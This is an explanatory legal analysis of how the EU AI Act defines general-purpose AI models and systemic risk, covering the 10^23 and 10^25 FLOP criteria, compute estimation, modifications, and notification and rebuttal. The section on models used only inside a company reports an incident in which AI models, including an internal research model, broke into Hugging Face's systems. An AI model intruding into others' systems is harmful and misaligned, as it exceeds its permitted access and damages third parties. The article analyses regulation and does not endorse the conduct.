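# How the EU AI Act defines general-purpose AI models and systemic risk

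## The four definitions and how they fit together

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages that run to August 2028. According to Tristan Marcelin of the Parliament's research service, in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. A tool that ranks job applicants is an AI system, and its maker's duties depend on that use. The language model inside the tool may also be used in a tutoring app and a legal search engine, and the company that trained the model has duties under a separate part of the law, Chapter V.

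Four definitions in Article 3 determine who falls under the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models and who has the heaviest duties in it. The defined terms are "general-purpose AI model", "high-impact capabilities", "systemic risk" and "general-purpose AI system".

### Models and systems

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act explains that the Act defines AI models separately from AI systems to provide legal certainty. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles. They guide interpretation but create no duties.) Models are essential components of AI systems, but they "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. For example, a set of trained weights on a server is a model, and it becomes a system when combined with a chat window, user accounts and moderation filters.

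The split also follows the supply chain. One company trains a model, and many others build on it without seeing how it was trained. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the model's maker therefore has particular responsibilities and must give those companies enough information to understand the model and meet their own obligations.

### The order of dependence

The wording below comes from the EU AI Act's *Article 3*.

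| Term | Operative wording | Depends on | What turns on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model, 3(63) | "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can go into many downstream systems | Nothing earlier in the list | Documentation and copyright duties |
| High-impact capabilities, 3(64) | capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models | General-purpose AI model | Classification as a model with systemic risk |
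| Systemic risk, 3(65) | a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, with a significant impact on the Union market, that can spread "at scale across the value chain" | High-impact capabilities | What the extra safety duties must address |
| General-purpose AI system, 3(66) | based on a general-purpose AI model, with "the capability to serve a variety of purposes" | General-purpose AI model | A few rules on supervision and transparency |

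If a model does not meet the first definition, that of a general-purpose AI model, the other three do not apply to it. A specialised model for designing proteins could be dangerous, but if it lacks generality it cannot pose "systemic risk" in the Act's sense, and Chapter V does not apply to it. The definition of a general-purpose AI system depends on the first definition but not on the middle two, so such a system can run on a model with or without systemic risk.

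None of the four definitions contains a number, so in practice they are applied using two figures for training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which Article 3(67) defines as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually hold real numbers. Multiplying two such numbers once is one FLOP. The figures are total counts, not speeds. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much.

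The higher figure has more legal weight because it is in the Act itself. The lower one appears only in non-binding guidelines that the European Commission published on 18 July 2025. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, assessing each case individually. A company is free to disagree with them, but it should expect to have to argue its case to the Commission.

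### Who has which duties, and since when

The duties fall on the "provider", which Article 3(3) defines as the person or body that develops a model, or commissions someone else to develop it, and then places it on the market under its own name or brand. A provider that charges nothing for its model is still a provider. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the Union for the first time, so a company based in California or Beijing is also a provider if it offers its model in the Union. In the Commission's reading, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is rare.

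Under the EU AI Act's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, for the authorities to request;
- give companies that want to build on the model information about its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs by which rights holders reserve their works;
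- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

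These provisions have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order risk mitigation, ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

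The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, still prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. But it soon began sending formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, reports that the first requests went out on 24 August 2026 and that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55.

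### How the Act came to have both terms

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no category for general-purpose AI. It sorted AI by use, so a model with many possible uses had no obvious place in it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the term "general purpose AI system" in its 2022 position and so continued to regulate systems. Parliament's 2023 position instead used "foundation model", a term researchers had coined two years earlier for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. In the December 2023 compromise, negotiators attached the new duties to models, as Parliament wanted, but called these models "general-purpose". They kept "general-purpose AI system" as a separate definition with a much smaller role.

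### The general-purpose AI system

Under Article 3(66), a general-purpose AI system must be based on a general-purpose AI model and must itself be usable for many different purposes, "both for direct use as well as for integration" into other systems. Recital 100 adds that this versatility has to come from integrating the model into the system. The recital also treats direct use and integration as alternatives, whereas the article's "both" could suggest that a system must be capable of each. Reading them as alternatives seems more sensible, since otherwise a maker could escape the definition by refusing to let anyone integrate its chatbot.

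A general chatbot clearly meets both conditions. A bot that only answers questions about train tickets meets the first but appears to fail the second. However, the test depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its maker intended. If passengers can easily get the ticket bot to write software, it becomes harder to classify.

The definition of a general-purpose AI system has fewer legal consequences than the other three. Chapter V's duties fall on providers of models, so a general-purpose AI system is subject to the same use-based rules as any other AI system. Those include the transparency rules in Article 50, which require providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video.

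Suppose a company called Alpha trains a model and offers its own chatbot on top of it, making it the provider of both. Even if Alpha never sells the model separately, recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market once the chatbot is available, and the duties for models apply in addition to those for systems. The exception is a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to any product or service for third parties, provided that people's rights are not affected.

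Now suppose that a second company, Beta, rents Alpha's model through an online interface and builds a recruitment tool that screens applicants. Under the Act, Beta is a "downstream provider". Alpha is still responsible for the model's documentation, its copyright policy and, if the model has systemic risk, the safety work, while Beta is responsible for the tool. Screening applicants is a high-risk use, so Beta will have to meet the high-risk requirements when they start to apply on 2 December 2027, and it will rely on information that Alpha must provide under Article 53. An employer that uses the tool is a "deployer", with separate and lighter duties.

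### Who supervises which product

The Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities normally supervise AI systems, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, transferred supervision of many systems to the Commission's AI Office. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 75* as amended, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems based on a general-purpose AI model where the same provider, or providers in the same corporate group, developed both. The AI Office therefore supervises Alpha's chatbot, while a national authority supervises Beta's recruitment tool. The rule covers systems "based on" a general-purpose model, whether or not they count as general-purpose AI systems, so if Alpha also sold the ticket bot, the AI Office would supervise that too.

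There are exceptions. National authorities keep:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure and for the administration of justice;
- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions.

The AI Office also supervises any AI system that is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act. If Beta's tool became part of such a platform, the AI Office would become its supervisor. The Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group as the provider. Recital 31 of the amending regulation justifies this arrangement by the reach of these systems and the need to keep their supervision consistent with that of models.

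New Articles 75a to 75c let the AI Office inspect premises, copy records, order access to a system and make a company's commitments binding. It can also impose fines, and periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will. If a national investigation of a high-risk system, such as Beta's, stalls because the authority cannot get information about the underlying model, the AI Office must supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days. If deployers can use a general-purpose AI system, as defined in Article 3(66), for at least one high-risk purpose and the system appears non-compliant, the national authorities must work with the AI Office to evaluate it.

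The same regulation left the four definitions unchanged. In Article 3, it only changed the definition of "safety component" and added definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps. Articles 51, 53 and 55 are also unchanged in the text as amended on 27 July 2026, as is Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk.

### Where does a model end?

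These definitions depend on distinguishing a model from a system, but the Act defines "AI system" and not "AI model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) argues that the boundary is too unclear to support the obligations that depend on it. The paper reviews academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and finds 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". Many derive from OECD texts, which first used "model" to mean a representation of the world and later used it to mean the component that produces outputs.

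Companies use "model" and "system" no more consistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filters that are part of the product rather than the model.

The problem becomes concrete when Beta changes what it rents. It might write standing instructions (a system prompt), connect a database, or train a small add-on that adjusts the weights. According to recital 97, fine-tuning can produce a new model, and Beta could then be its provider. But a change to the surrounding system cannot have that effect. The Commission's guidelines set a threshold for modifications, but Sun and colleagues object that they don't clearly define what is being modified.

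One proposal for today's neural networks defines a model as its trained parameters (weights) and the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models plus an interface to an environment and the configuration that connects the parts. A fine-tuning add-on is therefore part of the model, but system prompts, temperature settings and retrieval databases are not.

This settles most of Beta's questions, but not whether a filter is part of the model. Sun and colleagues first allow that a filter with trained parameters may be part of the model, but later class output filters as components of the system. Under their rule, trained parts form one model only when they cannot do their job separately. A trained filter usually can, which supports the second classification and would make the filter a small model in its own right.

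A clear technical line between model and system doesn't clearly divide the duties either. The code of practice that providers can use to show compliance lists input and output filters among the safety measures for models with systemic risk, so a model provider may meet its duties partly with system components. Sun and colleagues accept this. They think a company that sells a bundle containing a model remains a model provider whatever else is in the bundle, and that the exact boundary matters only for ensuring that an identifiable party bears each obligation. The boundary matters fairly little for Alpha, which answers to the same office for both layers, and more for Beta.

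Sun and colleagues propose putting the definitions into updated Commission guidelines without amending the Act. That would be quick, but the updated guidelines would bind the courts no more than the current ones do. It would also leave open how much a model must change to count as a new one, which they do not claim to resolve. The Commission's one-third rule already answers that question, and their definition would help in applying it by counting compute spent on training an add-on towards the third and excluding work on prompts or databases.

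## When a model counts as general-purpose

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. The model must display significant generality, competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and be suitable for integration into many downstream systems.

The generality and competence conditions overlap, because a model that does many distinct tasks well is already general. The Act does not specify a minimum number of tasks or a score that counts as competent. The integration condition excludes few additional models, because other developers could build almost any broadly capable model into their products. A model can qualify whether it is offered for download or only through an online interface.

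The definition also mentions training "with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, a model learns from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word of a text. Self-supervision is an example and not a condition, because the words "including where" introduce the phrase, and recital 97 lists unsupervised and reinforcement learning as other usual methods. If it were a condition, a company could avoid the Act by training a general model in some other way. The editors' note to *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes self-supervision look like a requirement by leaving out "including where", though the study itself quotes the definition in full.

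Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under recital 97, a model that began as an experiment comes under the Act once its developer places it on the market.

Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters (the values set during training) should count as general and competent if they were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. The recital doesn't define "a large amount of data". It also doesn't exclude smaller models, because it treats parameter count as only one possible sign of generality. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

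### The 10^23 FLOP criterion

Because the Act's wording doesn't give companies a test they can run on their own models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative criterion. A model should count as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text (including code) or speech, or produce images or video from text.

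The Commission considers it impossible to list the tasks that a general-purpose model must perform, and it wants a test that small companies can apply easily. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so one figure reflects both of the criteria in recital 98. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset. It treats language as especially important because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it believes no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. It accepts that image and video generators usually have narrower abilities, but includes them because they can produce varied content.

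In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for models that generate text or images. Several of the models used to set that figure came from universities and research non-profits, which had trained them only for research. The Commission later decided that these models were not typical of those the Act should cover, dropped them from its examples and raised the threshold tenfold.

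The criterion can be wrong in either direction, and the definition then prevails. In exceptional cases, a model above the threshold lacks the generality to count as general-purpose, or a model below it has the required breadth and competence. Two of the European Commission's examples are models trained with 10^24 FLOP. One, a language model trained on a broad range of text from the internet, is likely to be general-purpose. The other, trained only to transcribe speech, meets the criterion because it generates text, but it falls outside the definition because it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about models that only read text aloud or compose songs from prompts. Models that only play chess or forecast the weather don't meet the criterion, and neither would a protein-design model such as ESM3.

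None of the examples shows a general-purpose model below the threshold, so they offer little help to the maker of an unusually capable small model. It is also unclear whether specialised coding models count as general-purpose. In April the AI Office suggested that the provider of a model trained only on code could argue that the model's tasks were too narrow to qualify, but the final guidelines omit that example.

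The guidelines do not appear to have changed since July 2025. In May 2026 the European Commission's publication page still carried the date 18 July 2025 and listed no revision. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. But it describes the same 10^23 FLOP criterion, and its wording closely follows the Commission's summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The April date probably comes from an update to that page, and the July date is probably a typo for 2025.

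### Estimating training compute

Providers may estimate training compute with any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent. The European Commission describes two, one based on the model's architecture and one based on the hardware. For the 10^23 FLOP criterion, providers count only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, while the count for the 10^25 FLOP threshold is broader.

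For many large language models, the architecture-based estimate is:

C ≈ 6PD

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that each token requires. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula is meant for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the AI Office's April draft counted only the active ones.

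The hardware-based estimate is:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieve.

The guidelines' annex applies these methods to eight small models, which it does not name. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

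Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens:

6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

The larger model is below the threshold and the smaller one is above it, so the criterion and recital 98 conflict in both directions. The larger model has well over a billion parameters, and 3.3 trillion tokens is a large amount of data by any ordinary standard, so recital 98 points to general-purpose status and the criterion points against it. The smaller model meets the criterion with fewer than a billion parameters. The conflict over the larger model is more serious because recital 98 treats large models as general-purpose but doesn't exclude small ones. The Commission could classify the larger model as an exception, but its provider could not tell that from the criterion.

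The mismatch follows from the formula. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP only after training on about 17 trillion tokens, while a model with 70 billion parameters reaches it after about 240 billion. The smallest models that recital 98 covers therefore need the most training data to meet the criterion.

When an estimate is close to the threshold, a small change in assumptions can also move the model to the other side. The annex gives the example of an image generator with one billion parameters that took 200,000 hours of chip time to train. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50 percent utilisation, which gives about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. At 45 percent utilisation, the same model would fall just below the threshold.

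### How well compute tracks generality

The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart significantly from the technologically neutral definition of AI systems with which the Act began. This is a fair criticism of the compute criterion but not of Article 3(63), which contains no number and covers a general model however its developer trained it. In practice this distinction helps providers little, since the Commission starts from the criterion when it enforces the law.

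A more practical weakness is that training compute can greatly understate the capabilities of a distilled model. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and the provider need not count the compute used to train the larger model.

Burden and colleagues propose measuring capabilities directly. They test a model in four cognitive domains:

- attention and search;
- comprehension and expression;
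- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Each test question is rated for how much it demands of each ability. A model's score in a domain is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. The measure of generality is either the average of the domain scores or the number of domains in which the model passes. The researchers leave it to the authorities to set the cut-off.

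They found that capability generally rises with training compute, but with clear exceptions. A distilled 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek averaged 4.13, while Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, averaged 3.73. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 3.90 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 2.30.

These scores also show how hard it would be to replace compute with a capability test. Burden and colleagues suggest that a cut-off of about 4.0 would match most people's idea of a general-purpose model. They give GPT-4o as an example, but its average is below 4.0. The large Llama model would also fail, although Chapter V is plainly meant to cover models like it. A cut-off low enough to include GPT-3.5 Turbo would also include a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which averaged 2.35.

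This approach also has practical difficulties. The researchers want to tie the difficulty scale to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a level 3 question. Checking level 5 directly would take around 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions. Test questions can also leak into training data, and a provider could deliberately make its model underperform to escape the duties.

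In April 2025 the AI Office considered benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) "too immature" for reliable classification, and the final guidelines only leave open using them later. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission on the guidelines, accepts compute as the measure for now, partly because providers must track it anyway, but asks for an alternative based on capabilities. Combining the two seems sensible. Compute is easy enough to measure that it can be used to screen every model, and capability tests could settle disputed cases such as the 3.8-billion-parameter model.

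### One model or several?

Providers keep changing their models after the main training run, so they need to know when a change creates a new model, for which they have separate duties. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general capabilities. It counts anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same lifecycle, so it doesn't create a new model.

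If Alpha, the model developer in the earlier example, fine-tunes its model every month, it keeps one set of documentation and updates it. Under the same broad view, the extra time to comply for models released before August 2025 covers a model's entire lifecycle, so Alpha could keep improving a model from early 2025 without bringing its deadline forward. The April draft would have treated a provider's own modification as a new model if it used enough compute. Under the final guidelines, a provider can use more compute for later training than for pre-training and still have one model.

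Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate risks throughout the lifecycle, which includes training before release, yet Article 3(63) excludes models used for research or development before release from its definition of a general-purpose AI model. The two rules are compatible if the duties before release apply only to models that the developer plans to put on the market.

### Modifications by another company

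When another company modifies the model, the one-third rule applies instead. The European Commission set this threshold relative to the original model's training compute because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. If the company retrains the whole model, the number of parameters (P) cancels out of the formula C ≈ 6PD, so the company crosses the threshold when it uses more than a third as much data (D) as the original training did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than 5 trillion.

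The April draft would have covered far more companies because it set a fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A company fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model would reach that threshold after about 7 billion tokens.

A modifier may not know how much compute the original model took, and may be unable to estimate it. The Commission then substitutes one of two fixed figures:

- a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model has systemic risk;
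- a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, if it does not.

These figures are usually stricter than the normal rule because most models in each class used more compute than the threshold for that class. A modifier therefore has a reason to find out how much compute the original model actually used.

Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model without systemic risk has to document only their changes and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, they take on the full safety duties. Who legally counts as the modifier can depend on who controls the weights. For example, if company Beta fine-tunes company Alpha's model through an online interface and Alpha keeps the weights, Alpha may legally be the modifier.

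The final rule leaves a gap that the AI Office's draft had expressly closed. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25 FLOP, but the company does not become a provider under the criterion because it added less than a third of the original compute. The draft covered this case because nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk.

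Compute is also a rough guide to how much a modification changes a model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing behaviour before and after the change, either through scores in the same cognitive domains or by checking how similarly the two versions answer individual questions. According to the paper, some fine-tuning methods need much less compute than others, and removing abilities from a model is much easier than adding them. A modification could therefore change a model's behaviour considerably while using far less compute than the one-third threshold. The paper sets no threshold and concludes that proxies such as compute need experimental validation, for which it outlines a method. Until someone runs those experiments, the one-third figure rests mainly on the Commission's expectation that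 such a large modification will make a significant difference.

### Models used only inside a company

Some of the most capable models never reach customers. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover them. The article begins with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

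The European Commission's guidelines specify when recital 97's exemption for purely internal processes does not apply. Internal use counts as placing the model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union.

Internal AI research is harder to classify. A model that writes much of the code for a company's next commercial model could be essential to that product, but the company could argue that this use is research and development. Deciding by whether people's rights were affected could also be odd, since a company might learn that only after an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

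Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This comes directly after the exemption for internal use, which suggests that the exemption doesn't cover these models. But recitals create no duties, and the articles define placing on the market as a first supply for distribution or use on the Union market. A model used only inside its developer's offices in California doesn't easily fit that definition. The case for coverage is stronger when the developer depends on the model to provide a service in the Union, and weakest for a research model that contributes to no product there.

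## High-impact capabilities and the 10^25 FLOP presumption

Most models that fall under Article 55's extra safety duties do so because they have "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The standard therefore rises whenever someone trains a better model, so one that led the field in 2023 may no longer meet it by 2026.

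Article 3(64) doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced. A strict reading could cover only the best model, because the second-best doesn't match it. The European Commission instead asks whether a model is among the most advanced, and it expects the qualifying level to change as capabilities grow and risks evolve.

Under Article 51(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, technical tools such as benchmarks should determine whether a model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission is tasked with specifying those tools in delegated acts, which can supplement or amend parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. No such act appears to exist yet, so the working test is the presumption in Article 51(2), which applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute unless the provider rebuts it.

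A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could still match the capabilities of the most advanced models. It would then meet Article 51(1)(a), and the extra duties would apply to its provider from that moment. But in the Commission's reading, only a compute threshold currently triggers the duty to notify, either 10^25 FLOP or the one-third rule for modified models. The provider might therefore never tell the Commission about such a model.

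### A fixed number and a moving frontier

The threshold was close to the frontier when negotiators agreed on it in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about twice the threshold. Its estimate for xAI's 2025 model Grok-3 is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 46 times the threshold. Mistral Large, a French model trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, falls under the same presumption as Grok-3 although it took roughly a fortieth of the compute.

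*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At four-fold growth, a fixed threshold that starts level with the frontier would be a quarter of the frontier's compute after one year and one sixty-fourth after three.

No complete current count of models above 10^25 FLOP appears to be public. Epoch AI identified 33, plus 22 more that it could not rule out, but its list stops in mid-2025 and is best read as a minimum. In April 2026, the news service MLex reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026). Forecasts differ widely. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, while *Trends in Frontier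 AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

Even the 33 are uncertain, because many developers don't disclose enough to calculate compute directly. For some language models, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores. On models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model near the threshold could be put on the wrong side of it.

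### What counts towards the total

Recital 111 includes computation for activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. The European Commission considers an exhaustive list impossible, so its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The total includes:

- pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly updates the model's parameters;
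- generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples that the provider later discards;
- the earlier training of any weights that the provider merges into the model or uses as its starting point.

Providers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's weaknesses);
- failed or exploratory experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them;
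- training a parent model that the provider uses in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score outputs during training;
- repeating calculations to save memory.

The exclusion for distillation is hard to reconcile with the general rule, since a parent model's training contributes to what the smaller model can do. But counting the parent's compute would put every small model distilled from a parent above 10^25 FLOP over the threshold too, however weak the small model was.

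To see how the count works, suppose that Alpha, the model developer from the earlier examples, trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula 6PD, pre-training takes:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Five trillion of those tokens are private synthetic text, which Alpha generated with another model of the same size. Generating text requires only forward passes (running the model without updating it), so the factor is 2 instead of 6:

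2 × (100 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 1 × 10^24 FLOP

Fine-tuning adds 3 × 10^23, which brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. Alpha is 3 percent over the threshold.

With the permitted 30 percent margin of error, the true figure could be between about 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.34 × 10^25. Alpha must still notify, because its best estimate is above the threshold. But the Commission asks for the estimate to two significant figures, so Alpha would report 1.0 × 10^25, which makes the model appear to be exactly at the threshold rather than above it.

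The choice of estimation method could also decide whether a model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and architecture-based estimates for 23 models and found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both and use the geometric mean, but the Commission lets providers choose one.

If Alpha published its synthetic data, its total would fall to 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would no longer apply, although the model would be just as capable. The Commission makes this exclusion because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data, but the exclusion also gives a provider this close to the threshold a reason to publish.

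Experts have proposed narrower counts. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent as much compute. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, would count everything that directly updates the final parameters but leave out synthetic data that other models could reuse. Alpha would be below the threshold on either count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the Commission's broader count follows the law more closely, because recital 111 expressly lists synthetic data generation.

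### Notification and rebuttal

The procedure in Article 52 can begin before the model exists. Recital 112 assumes that developers plan large training runs and allocate compute in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. The notification states the estimate and how the provider reached it. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep tracking compute throughout the model's lifecycle, since later training could take the model over the threshold.

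Early notice has limited value for judging risk, because there is nothing to test yet. Erben and colleagues therefore proposed a short first notification, a fuller one after training and a third when the model is final.

A provider that disagrees with the classification can send arguments with its notification. Under Article 52(2), it has to show that, because of the model's specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The obvious way is to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Alpha would submit benchmark results or, before training, forecasts of them based on smaller models. The Commission strongly advises providers to add any other information that bears on capability, such as the architecture, the training data and techniques, and the tools the model will use.

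Alpha bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so Alpha has a better chance at 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP than a company at 10^26.

The timing could disadvantage Alpha, though, because the Commission compares its model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and Alpha may have to notify months before release. A model that would be among the best at notification could be well behind by the time customers first use it.

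Before rejecting Alpha's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Alpha remains bound by the extra duties while it waits, and neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the classification applies from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when it informs Alpha. Alpha must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information was seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

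Planned or existing safety measures are not grounds for an exemption. Suppose Alpha's model could help someone break into computer networks, but Alpha has trained it to refuse such requests. In the Commission's view, the model still poses systemic risks, which Alpha must keep assessing and mitigating. Alpha can count the refusal training towards its duties under Article 55. The Commission's position seems right, because an exemption based on safeguards would remove the legal duty to maintain them.

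That leaves little room for the other possible argument, that a model has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the Act requires both the capabilities and the risk. The Commission accepts that exceptions may exist, but its guidelines give no examples.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

In 2024, Heim and Koessler set out the case for compute thresholds. Models trained with more compute generally predict text better, and better prediction tends to come with greater capabilities. Developers can estimate compute before training, and outsiders such as cloud companies could check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Developers would also find it hard to evade the threshold by using less compute, since this usually makes the model weaker. Because compute is expensive, a threshold spares smaller developers.

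They called compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm, and proposed using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. They thought the Act mostly used it this way.

Erben and colleagues found that the link between pre-training compute and capabilities had weakened by 2025, though they still considered compute the best measure available before deployment. DeepSeek, for example, used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on training after the pre-training run, and this improved the model's reasoning disproportionately. In another case, fine-tuning with about 2 percent of the original compute raised a small model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 45 to 68 percent. Such results show that a little compute can greatly improve one skill. They are weaker evidence that a small model can match frontier models in general, because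 small models still seemed to reason less flexibly across subjects.

Algorithmic efficiency is a more general problem because developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of capability. Models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can now do things that once required more. However, Article 3(64) compares models with the most advanced ones, so this is a weaker reason to lower the threshold than it would be if the Act set a fixed level of capability. The leading developers benefit from the same improvements, and according to Erben and colleagues, the industry has tended to use these savings to train larger models, which keeps raising the frontier.

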